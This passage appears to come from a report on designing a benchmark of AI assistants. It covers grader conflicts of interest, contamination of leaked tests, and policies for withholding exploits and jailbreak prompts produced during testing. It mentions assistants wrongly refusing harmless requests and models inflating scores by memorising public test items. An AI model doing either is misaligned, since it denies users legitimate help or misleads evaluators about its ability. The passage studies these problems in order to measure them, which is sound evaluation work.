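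Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the answers, although it was also one of the eight models being tested. Another tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it on 60 of 64 answers. Three experts reviewed 200 answers, concentrating on uncertain ones, and upheld every label after discussion. This is reassuring, but a grader from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest. Providers' safeguards can also block a grader, because it has to read the same dangerous text. When this happened in the study, a team member labelled the answer.

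Jordan used two graders for each answer, neither from the company whose model was being tested, and counted an answer as help only if both agreed that it was. Young and Moody recommend using a panel of graders from several companies and publishing a measure of their agreement. People should still read the answers on which graders disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, since graders can agree and still be wrong.

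### Leaked tests

A test becomes less informative if models have seen it during training. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had scored 80% or more on nearly every pre-2025 reasoning benchmark in the survey. Models often did worse when researchers introduced a new test, either because it was harder or because familiarity had inflated the earlier scores. Similarly, a model that scores high on an older over-refusal test may have learned to recognise harmless questions, or it may have learned those particular prompts. The questions in 3R-Bench have also been public for years.

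A model may have already read a famous published write-up and dozens of articles about it, so it could summarize the write-up well without using the text in front of it. Researchers can check for this by changing a detail in a private copy. If they change the version containing the fix from Brackenfile 6.3 to 6.4 and the summary still says 6.3, the model is probably relying on memory.

Using documents that appeared after a model's training also helps, so the team would need to replace part of the collection regularly. It could keep some requests secret, although outsiders couldn't then check those results. Every score also needs a date. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment had names that didn't identify a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the experiment may be testing a different model.

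### Publishing harmful answers

Testing the upper rungs will probably produce some working exploits and jailbreak prompts. Publishing them with the results could do more harm than the assistants' ordinary answers. Young and Moody found that none of the 13 collections they reviewed had access restrictions, checks on who was asking for the data or a documented policy for removing dangerous material.

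Other researchers have been more careful with models' answers. Yang and colleagues did not run the models' instructions against live systems or release working exploits. Jordan plans to publish the test items, labels and code but withhold the models' responses to the harmful prompts.

The proposed test could follow a similar rule. Researchers would publish the list of documents, the panel's votes, all the scores, and the requests and answers for the first five rungs, except any answers that included attack code. They would share the withheld answers only with verified researchers or a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which could check a sample. If an answer revealed an unknown flaw, as could happen with agents like those in *ExploitGym*, the team would tell the product's maker before anyone else.

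Outsiders would have to trust those reviewers about how much harmful help each assistant gave. But they could check most of the wrongful refusals and inaccurate summaries themselves, because those answers would contain little that an attacker couldn't already read in the original documents.
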